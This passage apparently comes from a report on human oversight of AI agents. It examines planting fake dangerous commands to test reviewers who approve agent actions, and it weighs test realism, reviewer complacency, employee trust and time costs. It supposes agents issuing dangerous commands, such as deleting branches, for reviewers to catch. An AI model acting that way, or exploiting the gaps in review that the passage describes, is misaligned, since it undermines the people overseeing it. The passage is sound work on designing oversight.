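### Recognisable tests, lost trust and wasted effort

Reviewers who know about the tests may start looking for signs of a test instead of signs of danger. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise this concern about baggage screening. Software can avoid obvious clues, such as a delay before each planted prompt, but making the planted commands believable is harder. A command that fits the task too well may have no clear right answer. For example, if the user asked the agent to clean up old branches, rejecting a command that deletes some of them could be a mistake.

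Frequent tests could also make people take real dangers less seriously. With 20 tests for every 5 dangerous commands, four in five dangerous-looking prompts would be fake. Rejecting is the right answer either way, but someone who rejects a real command and assumes it was a test might never ask why the agent tried to run it. The software should therefore clearly show when a rejected command was real.

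Employers can also lose their employees' trust if they plant test items secretly or punish people for missing them. Chen and Howe's results suggest that an employer could announce the tests in advance and hide only which prompts are fake.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is weak grounds for any of these, because even a reviewer with a hit rate of 80% misses one test in five. That reviewer would still miss two in a row 4% of the time.

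The tests themselves should take little time. If reading a prompt takes ten seconds and the feedback three, four tests a day take less than a minute and 21 take about four and a half minutes. By the formula, 21 tests a day would also lead the developer to reject about seven more safe commands a day, which would take perhaps a minute each. Each extra catch would then take about half an hour, roughly the same as with swiping, if the developer's criterion moved as far as the formula predicts.

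Planted tests may be less necessary as a remedy for declining attention when a flagger already removes most routine prompts. The employer would still need them to measure the hit rate, but even 20 tests would make up about one prompt in seven if reviewers saw only 118 flagged prompts, as in the example of 10,000 actions.
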